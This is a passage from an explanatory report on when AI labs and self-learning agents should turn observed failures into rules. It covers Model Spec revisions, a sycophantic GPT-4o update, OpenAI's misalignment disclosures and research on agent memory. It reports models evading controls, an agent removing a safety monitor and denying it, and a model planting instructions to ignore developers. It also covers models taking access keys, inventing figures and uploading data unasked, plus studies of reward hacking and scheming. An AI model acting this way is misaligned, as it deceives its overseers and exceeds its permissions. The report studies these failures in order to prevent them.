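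Along with the March account, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a few examples each. Newer models comply more often. OpenAI considers most of the improvement real but attributes a small part to judging older models by newer policies. With so few examples per statement, the test can detect that a model habitually ignores a rule but will usually miss a rare failure. A model that broke a rule in one relevant conversation out of 20 would still pass three test examples 86% of the time.

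### No published threshold

Neither OpenAI's account nor Anthropic's constitution sets a number or rate of failures at which the company adds a rule. Labs also have little outside guidance to draw on. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) write in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers around the world have begun to publish such documents, but that little independent guidance exists for writing them.

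The break-even formula gives no single number either, but a lab could publish criteria that vary with the harm, like Google's triggers for postmortems. It could also publish the number of failures behind each new clause. If it publishes neither, outsiders can't easily tell whether it reacted to an anecdote or waited too long.

### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI reorganised the Spec on October 29, 2026, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. The main changes come from that comparison and from Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026):

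| Subject | Change |
|---|---|
| Context | New guidance on using past conversations and memories to work out what a person wants |
| People's own choices, social norms | New defaults |
| Oversight | New section on supporting correction and shutdown, and on flagging signs of misalignment |
| Indirect action | New note that the model should not get round a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly |
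| Side effects | Longer guidance, but users can now explicitly override it |
| Style | OpenAI retired most of the detailed guidance |

The guidance on side effects matters most for lost files. It used to have root-level authority, which neither users nor developers can override. Mowshowitz regrets that it was demoted, but reports an AI model's assessment that the change makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. The change wouldn't affect the invented case either. The user never told the agent it could discard the edits, so the default would still apply.

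OpenAI wants the model's style to adapt to each person's preferences, so it needs fewer general rules about style. It kept a stronger default on objectivity. A user can ask the model to argue for one side, but the model should not choose a side because it guesses the user would like that. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI also cut back sections on loving humanity and being curious, and doesn't accept that these were matters of style.

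OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives general reasons for the revision. It says the company's models are getting smarter and taking more consequential actions, so they need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address. It also promises further changes as OpenAI learns from research, real-world use and feedback. But some of the new text resembles a response to particular failures. For example, the model must now treat the side effects of its actions as real even when the task looks like a test. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that models under evaluation escaped their intended controls and broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

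*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) points out that a week before the revision, OpenAI had reported another failure, in which an agent removed a safety monitor and then denied it. A week would be a short time to write a clause and get it through a company-wide review, so the timing is weak evidence that the two are connected. If OpenAI recorded which failures had led to each clause, later reviewers could rerun those failures and see whether the clause was still needed.

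### The goblins

OpenAI has published one case in enough detail for readers to follow the evidence from the first anecdote to the remedy. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless habit that OpenAI's models had developed of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff looked into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and "gremlin" by 52%. The company did not consider this especially alarming.

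As a decision about whether to add a rule, that was reasonable. A rise of 175% means 2.75 times as many mentions of goblins, but OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, so they may still have been rare. An odd metaphor also does almost no harm, so even a rule with few drawbacks would hardly have been worth adding.

A few months later GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase, which users noticed too. This time OpenAI compared groups of users. ChatGPT let people choose a personality for the model, and one of the options, "Nerdy", came with a prompt that asked for playful language. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Dividing mentions by responses for each group gives:

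(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

The average Nerdy response therefore mentioned goblins 78 times as often as the average response without that personality. This ratio is calculated the same way as the proportional reporting ratio in drug safety, but OpenAI could count every response instead of relying on complaints. OpenAI also reasoned that if the goblins came from a general internet trend, they would have been spread more evenly across responses.

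OpenAI knew where to look from the ratio of 78, but not why it was happening. The prompt itself could explain part of it, and so could the users, since people who choose a nerdy personality may talk more about fantasy games. OpenAI then examined the training. During reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers to the same task, and a reward score determines which kinds of answer it will give more often. OpenAI used Codex to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the score meant to encourage the Nerdy personality was higher for answers with those words. If the words had made no difference to the score, the figure would have been about half. Because both answers responded to the same task, differences between users couldn't explain the result.

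OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet during training the creatures also became more common without it, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which the reward made goblins more frequent in the model's answers, some of those answers became examples for further training, and the model became even more likely to use the word. When staff searched the examples used to train GPT-5.5, they found many goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and frogs. Most of the mentions of frogs were legitimate, so a ban on every creature in the list would have removed appropriate uses.

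OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. A rule for Nerdy users alone would have fit the 66.7% figure but failed to stop this, because the cause of a failure can affect everyone even when the failure is concentrated in one group of users.

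OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the prompt for GPT-5.5 in Codex after employees noticed in early testing that the model often mentioned them. That was enough evidence for a stopgap that would bother almost nobody, especially as OpenAI also published a command that lets users start Codex without the instruction.

If OpenAI staff had compared personalities in November, they might have found the reward responsible before GPT-5.5 learned from its results. But tracing the origin of every word whose use nearly tripled would take up most of a lab's time, since news and fashions change what people talk about. Comparing groups of users takes much less work than auditing the training, and would be a sensible next step after any unexplained jump in a word's use. Even if a few goblins do little harm, the same feedback loop could spread a worse habit.

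### When good scores outweighed the testers

Half a year before the first goblin count, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, despite having received a vague warning about a more serious problem. The update, fully rolled out on April 25, 2025, made the model sycophantic, meaning that it put pleasing users ahead of honesty or their interests. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on April 27 to limit the damage and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

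OpenAI explained the decision a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned with tone and style and didn't specifically report sycophancy. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The company chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and later called this the wrong decision.

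The numbers from the trial with users were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the trial measured approval, which the update had already rewarded in training. The new reward was based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI concluded that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. If people like flattery, a model that learns to flatter them will do well in such a trial. The thumbs-up ratings in Anthropic's later study of Claude conversations also suggest this. The testers' unease was vague, but it didn't depend on what users enjoyed.

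It is harder to say how much weight such unease deserves in general. We know about these testers because the release went badly. They may have felt uneasy about many updates that turned out fine, and OpenAI hasn't published how often that happens. But their warning only had to justify more testing before an update reached hundreds of millions of people, not a permanent change. If such warnings were right one time in ten, a week's delay would often be worth it.

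The Model Spec had contained a section against sycophancy since February 2025, so a new clause would not have helped. OpenAI instead changed how it approves releases. It promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it can't measure them precisely and user trials look good. It also planned tests for sycophancy and an early trial phase for volunteers.

In the goblin case, a researcher's anecdote led to a count within the same investigation, but nobody ran a count to check the testers' impression. Staff could have taken a few hundred conversations in which the user was wrong or about to do something rash, and counted how often the old and new versions agreed with the user.

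### Reporting a failure before deciding on a rule

In September 2026, under pressure, OpenAI set up a separate procedure for telling the public about misbehaving models. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), outside researchers had found about 17,000 posts on a wiki for German software developers that had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed that its agents had written to outside websites. It promised a framework for reporting such behaviour and published it 11 days later, with six new cases.

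OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers how the company tracks, investigates and discloses cases. It gives priority to new mechanisms, such as new ways for models to act without authorisation, coordinate with one another or evade oversight, as ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) describes. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, give the deadlines:

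| Track | Time until OpenAI reports publicly |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, usually a complex case that involves other organisations | Longer |

OpenAI may publish a first notice before an investigation ends, though legal, security and disclosure obligations can delay the details. Employees who want to disclose a case but are overruled can take it to senior leadership.

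Under the framework, OpenAI leans towards disclosing an incident even when it is unsure how much the incident matters, so a single case can be enough for a report. This low threshold suits reports because they don't restrict how anyone uses a model.

In one of the six cases, an unreleased model wrote instructions into its own summaries of earlier work, including directions to ignore developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In another, a model searched the code-sharing site GitHub for other people's access keys and invented earnings figures when it couldn't get the real ones. Models also uploaded data to public file-hosting services in October and January without asking the user. In a further case, cooperating agents uploaded a workbook so that other agents could fetch it.

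The uploads show how a team can go from such reports to a remedy. They had different purposes, but one change would address them all, so the counting rule suggested earlier would group them together. The agents that shared the workbook had already been told to use only local files, so another written instruction seems unlikely to help. A block on uploads that is enforced outside the model would work whether or not an agent followed its instructions. Fried and Sabin note that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of the recent incidents. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told them that the company had lacked sufficient controls and that its models had improved faster than it expected.

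The main criticism is that OpenAI alone decides which cases to publish. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that the process "remains internal and voluntary", but called it a step in the right direction. The wiki posts partly support this criticism, since the public learned of them from outsiders. OpenAI also disclosed the earliest of the six cases 11 months after it happened, so deadlines that start only after an employee flags a case may not prevent long delays. OpenAI wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

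Even an honest selection would be unsuitable for estimating rates. The framework favours new mechanisms, so the tenth instance of a known failure is less likely to appear than the first, although the tenth may be the one that justifies a rule. The 27 summaries also lack a denominator. OpenAI could add to each report the number of runs it searched and the number in which it found the behaviour. It could also list by type the flagged cases it decided not to publish, much as Europe's drug regulator counts the potential signals it closes.

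### Anthropic's preference for judgment

In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic says it generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules, and tries to explain the rules it does impose. It accepts that rules are more predictable and transparent, that violations are easier to spot, and that a manipulative user has a harder time arguing a model out of them. But rule writers can't foresee every situation, and a model that follows a rule rigidly can defeat its purpose.

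Anthropic thinks firm rules make most sense in three circumstances:

- Errors would be so severe that people need to be able to predict and check the model's behaviour.
- The model's own judgment may not be reliable enough.
- Without a firm commitment, people would have an incentive to manipulate the model.

The January text contains a short list of absolute prohibitions that fit these criteria, including serious help with weapons capable of mass casualties.

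Repeated failures bear on the second of these conditions because they are evidence that the model's judgment is unreliable, though none of the conditions is itself a count of failures. If the invented agent destroys unfinished edits in 30% of replays, its developers have a reason not to leave the decision to it. A team that followed Anthropic's approach might first explain to the agent why unfinished work is valuable, then replay the case to see whether the failure rate fell. It would reserve a firm prohibition for actions like destroying a production database.

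Anthropic also argues that a narrow rule can change more than the behaviour it covers. Its example is a model trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this doesn't help the person. This training might teach the model that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to, which could affect its behaviour in unrelated conversations. On this view, a company that adds a defensive rule after each embarrassing incident could make its model more defensive in general.

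If this is right, the term c in the break-even formula should include harm in unrelated tasks, where few people would look for the effects of a rule about emotional conversations. The argument applies mainly to rules the model is trained on. A line in an instruction file can also affect unrelated work, but only until someone deletes it.

### The case for explicit rules

In its March account, OpenAI argues that even a capable model needs more than a short list of goals. A smart model can solve a mathematics problem, but intelligence alone can't settle which trade-offs people ought to make when their values conflict. OpenAI argues that if the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would have no way to debate which content a model should refuse to provide, and the model would decide. The company compares the Spec to a written constitution and the case law that interprets it. It thinks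 that ambiguity becomes more harmful as models become more capable and more widely used.

Explicit rules also make it possible to count failures. OpenAI wants its rules to be clear enough that a reader can take a realistic request and write an answer that another reader will recognise as clearly inside or outside them. A good case definition lets people agree in the same way. If the standard is good judgment, two reviewers may disagree about whether the agent failed, and then the team can't tell whether failures are becoming more common. A public rule also lets users tell whether surprising behaviour is a fault or intended.

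The two companies are closer in practice than these arguments suggest. Anthropic has some absolute prohibitions, and OpenAI now wants its models to look beyond literal instructions. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model fails in unanticipated cases if it only follows instructions literally, but takes away a person's control if it privately decides what they "really" want. OpenAI wants the model to raise the concern and let the person choose. Mowshowitz still thinks the contrast with Anthropic has, if anything, widened, because OpenAI continues to write principles for action while Anthropic emphasises character.

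Explicit rules work only if their examples explain the difficult cases. Mowshowitz complains mainly that many of the new examples in the October revision have answers that several principles would support, so they don't teach a reader or a model what to do when those principles conflict. OpenAI's own standard from March says that an example should show a difficult conflict and resolve it. Real incidents are a good source of such examples because at least one model has already handled each of them wrongly.

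### Experiments on rules and generalisation

Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) tested parts of this dispute in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. They trained models on feedback from another model, which judged answers by written principles. Some principles targeted particular problems, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation. Another experiment used a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models trained with it expressed no interest in power, although the principle didn't mention power. Detailed principles still gave better control over specific kinds of harm. These results support starting with a general principle and adding specific rules where failures persist, but the models were much weaker than today's.

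There is stronger evidence that narrow training can have broad effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. Afterwards, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code. When the users in the examples instead asked for insecure code for a security class, training on the same code produced almost none of this broader harm. What the model learned apparently depended on what the behaviour implied about its character, as it must for Anthropic's argument to hold.

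MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a similar effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. A model that learned to cheat on programming tests also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

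These models learned to do something bad, whereas a defensive rule teaches a model to be too cautious. Someone could accept both results and still doubt that training a model to recommend a therapist would make it selfish. The goblin case is closer to ordinary practice. OpenAI rewarded a style in one narrow setting and found it elsewhere, without having trained the model on anything harmful. But the spread of a word doesn't show that the model had changed its view of itself.

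Explicit principles can generalise well too. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI taught the model o3 to reason about a short set of written principles against deception and covert action. In test situations unlike those used in training, covert actions fell from 13% of runs to 0.4%. The trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which accounts for some of the improvement, so the reduction in real use may be smaller. The principles came with reasons and covered a broad class of behaviour, so the result supports explained principles more than it supports a prohibition written after one incident.

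A lab could test Anthropic's example by training one copy of a model always to recommend professional help and a second copy on the reasons for recommending it and the exceptions, while leaving a third unchanged. It would then compare how the three copies treat users in unrelated tasks, such as whether each copy, when working as a coding agent, tells the user that it has overwritten someone's work.

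## Agents that write rules from their own failures

At OpenAI and Anthropic, people decide whether a failure should lead to a rule. Some agents now decide this themselves after every task and read their rules before the next one. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, which IBM has built into its assistant CUGA and its business platform watsonx Orchestrate.

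### From a run to a stored lesson

The loop has five steps:

1. The agent attempts a task, and the system records every action and result.
2. A judge decides whether the run succeeded. In IBM's main experiments the judge was a benchmark's automatic tests, so the model didn't mark its own work.
3. A language model reads the record and writes one to three short lessons about what to do differently next time.
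4. The system stores the lessons and merges those that amount to the same advice.
5. On a later task, the system adds some or all of the stored lessons to the agent's instructions.

A stored lesson is a standing rule, though usually a mild one, since it offers advice and blocks nothing.

Jayaram and colleagues ran this loop with DeepSeek-V3.2 on AppWorld, the simulated set of everyday apps. From 147 practice runs, the model wrote 290 lessons, 62 from failures and 228 from successes. Merging them left 191 guidelines, each with a support count (the number of lessons behind it). The support count was one for 144 of the guidelines. These counts were easy to get wrong. An early version of the software counted a lesson twice if the model listed it twice during a merge, and another version lost the counts.

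### The gates in use

Systems differ in the evidence they require before they keep or trust a lesson. ExpeL and ACE, two earlier research systems, use votes (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, *Many Steps into One*, 2026). IBM's altk-evolve library uses support counts. DiscernMem (Hao, Cai and colleagues, *Remembering Is Not Enough*, 2026) and a memory system for robots (Liu, Sun and colleagues, *BetaMem*, 2026) rerun tasks to measure the effect of a change.

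| System | Evidence | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| ExpeL | A language model's votes | A new lesson starts with 2 points. It gains 1 for each upvote or edit, loses 1 for each downvote, and disappears at 0. |
| ACE | Counts of helpful and harmful uses | The software flags a lesson that has at least one harmful use and no more helpful uses than harmful ones. |
| altk-evolve | Support count | When it selects lessons, the software always includes those with a support of three or more, then adds others from similar tasks. |
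| DiscernMem | Replays with and without the lesson | A lesson becomes fully active after tests on at least two tasks other than its source, if it helps on average and harms none. |
| BetaMem | Replays of the old and new rule on separate cases | A repair must beat the old rule by a margin set in advance, then pass a limited live trial. |

ExpeL, altk-evolve and DiscernMem all let a lesson influence the agent after a single run. Their gates mainly affect how long the lesson lasts or how widely it applies. As in the earlier small-company example, adding a rule this early makes sense only if the system can reliably remove it later.

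DiscernMem sets three conditions for storing a lesson from one run. The agent must have made an identifiable decision, an observed result must connect that decision to progress or to avoiding an error, and the advice must still make sense without the names and values of the original task. A low score or an unexplained failure isn't enough. The invented agent's lost edits wouldn't qualify either, because the agent never demonstrated a safer alternative and DiscernMem's prompt tells the model not to guess one. A run in which the agent saved a copy first could qualify.

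When a stored lesson lowers the score in a replay, DiscernMem checks whether the lesson was wrong or was applied to the wrong kind of task. One rule let the agent drop a ball only if the target location was "reachable and valid". The agent couldn't observe whether a location was valid, so it repeatedly picked up and dropped the same ball until DiscernMem deleted that clause. Another rule, about identifying a film's director, led the agent to reject the right answer to a question about a composer. DiscernMem left that rule's wording unchanged because it was sound for questions about directors. Scores on planning and programming tasks fell by about two to three points when Hao and colleagues switched off the tests that each repair must pass, but they ran each set-up only once.

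BetaMem has the strictest checks on changing a rule. When the evidence supports a diagnosis of which rule caused a failure, the software proposes a change to that rule alone; otherwise it changes nothing. A separate program then replays the old and new versions on cases that weren't used to write the change. BetaMem keeps the old version in case the new one does badly. Liu and colleagues report tests of individual parts of the memory, but these don't show how much the checks help.

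Some published tools use a fixed number of occurrences as the threshold. altk-evolve always includes a lesson once it reaches three occurrences. ClawHub's *Agent Failure Loop*, an add-on that turns recurring failures into lines in AGENTS.md, lets the user choose the minimum. It groups failures by a digital fingerprint of the text describing their cause, so it may count two reports of the same fault separately if they are worded differently.

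### What a minimum of three leaves out

IBM tested how an agent performs when it receives only the lessons that have come up repeatedly. The table gives the share of 168 AppWorld tasks that each model completed, with the number of guidelines in brackets.

| Model | No guidelines | Higher-support guidelines only | All guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.8% | 88.4% (29, support of at least three) | 93.2% (164) |
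| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8% | 85.7% (47, support of at least two) | 89.3% (191) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9% | 53.6% (24) | 51.2% (199) |

For GLM-5.3-Flash, setting a minimum of three removed 135 of the 164 guidelines and nearly all of the benefit. Jayaram and colleagues ran each of these set-ups twice, and both runs with all the guidelines beat every other run. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the 144 one-off guidelines added six completed tasks, just above the five-task difference that the researchers treat as noise. They chose that limit after about 32 of the 168 tasks switched between pass and fail in identical runs. The weaker gpt-oss-120b did no better with the full set than with its 24 best-supported guidelines. It did best, at 55.4%, with about 29 guidelines that the software selected for the task.

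A single occurrence can therefore be enough for advice that a capable model can safely ignore when it doesn't apply. The break-even formula gives the same answer when the cost c is small. Here c isn't zero, since the full set increased the text that DeepSeek-V3.2 processed per task by 78%. However, most of the set's lessons came from successes. A rule that makes an agent stop and ask a question has a much higher c, so these results don't justify adding one after a single failure.

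### A popular lesson that was wrong

One guideline with a high support count was to keep requesting pages of a list until a page held fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the app returned five items per page by default, so the agent took the first page for the last and missed everything after it. Without any guidelines, it had passed the same task.

The researchers rewrote the guideline by hand, instructing the agent to set an explicit page limit and continue until a page came back empty. The agent then passed the task, and its completion rate on hard tasks rose from 66.7% to 73.0%. That gain is four of the 63 hard tasks, small enough to be due to chance. The agent's success on the one task it had failed is better evidence, because readers can see in the log why the old wording failed and the new one worked.

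A lesson with a high support count has come up in many runs, but it may still be wrong. The same model wrote every copy and may have made the same wrong assumption each time, so the copies aren't independent evidence. The faulty advice also works whenever a list fits on one page, so successful runs on short lists would keep confirming it. Replaying a task with a longer list, once with the guideline and once without, could have exposed the error. Jayaram and colleagues now say they wouldn't leave such a loop unattended without a check for lessons that are wrong or out of date.

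### Why vote counters keep stale rules

A rule can also be right at first and become wrong when an app, a fact or a model changes. Zhou and colleagues show mathematically that simple vote counters, which are supposed to remove such a rule, remove it slowly or not at all.

Suppose a counter adds 1 each time a rule works and subtracts 1 each time it fails. If the stale rule fails in a share q of its uses, the counter changes on average by

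(1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q per use

Suppose the rule started with 2 points, as in ExpeL, and failed in 5% of its first 200 uses. It then has 2 + 190 − 10 = 182 points. If a change makes it fail 75% of the time, it loses an average of half a point per use and takes about 364 more uses, including about 273 failures, to reach zero. If the change makes it fail 25% of the time, five times as often as before, its score still rises by an average of half a point per use.

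When q is below one half, a counter with k points has only this chance of ever reaching zero:

(q ÷ (1 − q))ᵏ

With q = 0.25 and ExpeL's two starting points, the chance of removal is (1/3)² = 1/9, so even a rule that was stale from its first use has an 89% chance of staying forever. For ACE, the chance of staying is 1 − 2q, or 50%. With 182 points of credit, removal is practically impossible.

Capping the credit helps, because it turns the counter into a form of CUSUM, in which a long good spell can't hide a recent change. But equal weights still suit only a rule that fails most of the time once it is stale. The best weights depend on the failure rates before and after the change, q₀ and q₁:

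- weight of a failure: ln(q₁ ÷ q₀) = ln(0.25 ÷ 0.05) = 1.61
- weight of a success: ln[(1 − q₀) ÷ (1 − q₁)] = ln(0.95 ÷ 0.75) = 0.24

A failure should therefore count about seven times as much as a success. Suppose a suspicion score gains 7 for each failure, loses 1 for each success and never falls below zero. The score tends to fall by 0.6 per use while the rule is sound and to rise by 1 per use once it is stale. With an alarm threshold that wrongly removes a sound rule about once in 160,000 uses, the score detects a stale rule about 41 uses after it goes stale. A capped counter with equal weights takes nearly six times as long.

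The researchers also tested the counters on five small open models. Each model stored shortcuts for answering multi-step questions, and the researchers then edited the facts behind those shortcuts. At the end, the ExpeL-style counter still had 50% of the 156 stale shortcuts in use, the ACE-style counter had 47%, and a detector that used the better weights had 2%. The average delay was about 4,000 uses for the counters and 67 for the detector. The researchers assumed one accurate vote for each checked use, but the real systems take votes from a language model.

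On facts that changed naturally in Wikidata, a public database, the counters left 84% of stale shortcuts in use, compared with 37% for the detector. Yet the counters were 3.5 percentage points more accurate overall than the researchers' cautious method, because most changes were small and a slightly outdated shortcut still beat working out the answer again. A rule that has become less reliable may still be better than no rule, so a team should compare the agent's performance with and without it.

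Votes are even less informative about a rule against a rare failure. In the invented case, 199 of every 200 sessions with uncommitted work end without a loss. A useless rule against such losses would therefore get 199 votes in favour for each vote against. Comparing replays with and without the rule avoids this problem, because sessions that would have gone well anyway don't count in the rule's favour.

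### Rewriting makes lessons worse

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied what happens when a model keeps revising its stored lessons. They chose 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, a test of abstract pattern-finding, that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. They gave the model the correct solutions and had it update its lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19. When it instead wrote its lessons from the whole set at once, it still solved all 19.

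A larger test used 33 puzzles that the model could solve without memory, with ten runs of each set-up. Average accuracy was 58.5% with no memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. This fall is better evidence of harm than the drop from 33 to 20 in the number of puzzles solved at least once in ten runs. That drop overstates the harm because the initial 33 largely reflects how the researchers chose the puzzles.

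To find the cause, they let GPT-5.4 learn from the same solutions in the same order and changed only what it could do to its memory:

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons while seeing the old ones, but change nothing | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
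| Keep the original solutions and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Rewriting damaged the lessons because the model merged those from different kinds of puzzle and dropped the conditions under which they applied. When the model practised on only one kind, rewriting fitted the lessons to the exact examples, and they failed on slight variations. In the invented case, "save a copy before you restore a file" could become "save a copy before you change a file" after a few revisions, and the agent would do extra work in nearly every session.

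More capable models have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues also gave four models full control of their own memory, and all four improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80%, and fell to 68% by step 400. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, still above where it started.

### Errors that outlive the rule

Deleting a bad lesson may not remove its effects. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle it calls error reproduction, in which a faulty lesson shapes a run, the system stores the record of that run, and the model later derives the same faulty lesson from the record.

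The invented agent could easily enter this cycle. If its judge checks only whether the tests pass, the run that destroyed the user's edits counts as a success. A model that reads the record might conclude that restoring the last committed version is a good fix for failing tests. Later runs that follow this advice will also pass, and each will count as further evidence for it.

Wang and colleagues tested a design that keeps the records of past runs but discards every lesson after one use. For each new task, the agent either reads relevant records directly or derives fresh advice from them. The researchers compared this with a version that stored the advice:

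| Model and benchmark | Advice discarded | Advice stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household tasks | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, online shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, online shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Across nine combinations of model and benchmark, the discarding design averaged 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for an agent that used only stored records and 49.0% for one that used only stored lessons. An agent without memory averaged about 41%, so stored lessons helped overall, but less than the records they came from.

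The evidence for the cycle is weaker. Lessons that descended from a suspect lesson were more often suspect in most of the six settings checked, but harder tasks could explain why both were suspect. In a separate test of the immediate effect of wrong advice, the agent completed 23% of 30 AppWorld tasks without advice, 40% with correct advice and 20% with deliberately wrong advice. Compared with no advice, wrong advice led to about one more failure and correct advice to about five fewer.

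### Keeping the source with the lesson

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi et al., 2026) describes WikiTrace, a system that keeps the lessons but lets the agent check them. It links each lesson to the full record of the run it came from and to a summary of why that run succeeded or failed. WikiTrace prompts the agent to open these sources when a lesson lacks a needed detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run.

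The team first looked at 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved three times out of three without memory. A language model compared each failed run with a successful one and traced 184 of the failures (52%) to a stored item:

- 70 items were wrong.
- 45 were valid, but the agent misused them.
- 41 were valid, but the agent applied them in the wrong situation.
- In 28 cases the agent followed one item although the memory held a better one.

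According to one wrong lesson, a household task was finished once an object was beside a lit lamp. The record of the run that the lesson came from contradicted this, so an agent with access to the record could have found the mistake.

On eight sets of tasks, the agent averaged 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the linked sources as well. Lee and colleagues also measured how often the agent failed tasks that it usually solved without memory. It failed 6.5% of attempts with the lessons alone and 4.5% with WikiTrace. When they reran it without memory, it failed 9.7% through ordinary variation. Older memory systems, including ExpeL, had failure rates about that high or higher.

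Some of WikiTrace's advantage may come from its instructions rather than the records. It did better than the lessons alone even in runs where the agent opened no source, perhaps because the instructions made the agent more selective about which lessons to follow.

On two benchmarks, an agent that learned only from failed runs scored higher than one that learned only from successful runs. But lessons from failures also did more harm than lessons from successes. Without access to the sources, they led the agent to fail tasks it could already do at rates of 9.3% and 9.4%. Access reduced these rates to 7.1% and 8.9%. A failed run doesn't show which of its many actions caused the failure, so a model that writes a lesson from it has to guess.

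### From benchmarks to working agents

The results of these studies seem to conflict on whether more lessons help. IBM's stronger models did best when given all their lessons, while Zhang and colleagues' agents got worse as lessons accumulated. The difference probably comes from how each system treats old lessons. IBM's software wrote its lessons from one fixed set of runs and merged only near-duplicates, and WikiTrace never edits its lessons. Zhang and colleagues found the worst results when the model kept rewriting earlier lessons. All of the studies support keeping the original records, either for the agent to read or for someone to check a lesson against later.

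Benchmarks differ from real use in ways that favour automatic learning. AppWorld provides a reliable verdict on every task, but Jayaram and colleagues note that production logs rarely do. Its tasks resemble one another, so a lesson from one may help with many others. A program can also reset and rerun them, whereas real tasks can involve irreversible actions, for which Hao and colleagues acknowledge their replays are unsuitable.

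Evidence from IBM's products is still limited. In watsonx Orchestrate, an assistant submitted an expense claim twice because it hadn't first converted the receipt to a format the system accepted. After learning from that run, it converted the receipt first on a later claim and submitted once. This one example shows that advice from a single failure can carry over to a new task in a real product.

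The largest gap concerns rare, serious failures. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs has only a 15% chance of appearing in a set of 168 tasks, so the experiments show little about rules against losses like the invented team's. An automatic gate may even remove such rules. DiscernMem deactivates a new lesson that changes the agent's actions on five tasks but never changes the score. "Save a copy before you restore a file" would probably meet that description. Even if the score counted lost edits, five sessions with uncommitted work would have a 98% chance of containing no loss. A team can let its agent manage low-stakes advice about page limits and file formats, but people should decide whether to keep the rules that protect users' work.

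## What added rules do to an agent, and how to test and remove them

A rule that protects users' work can still make an agent slower, more expensive or worse at other tasks. The break-even formula counts these side effects against a rule, but a team has to measure them first. Suppose a new line in the invented agent's prompt lowers its success rate by three percentage points. At 20,000 sessions a day, 600 more tasks fail. If each failure wastes ten minutes, users lose 6,000 minutes a day, two and a half times what they lose each day to destroyed edits.

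### Success rates and running costs

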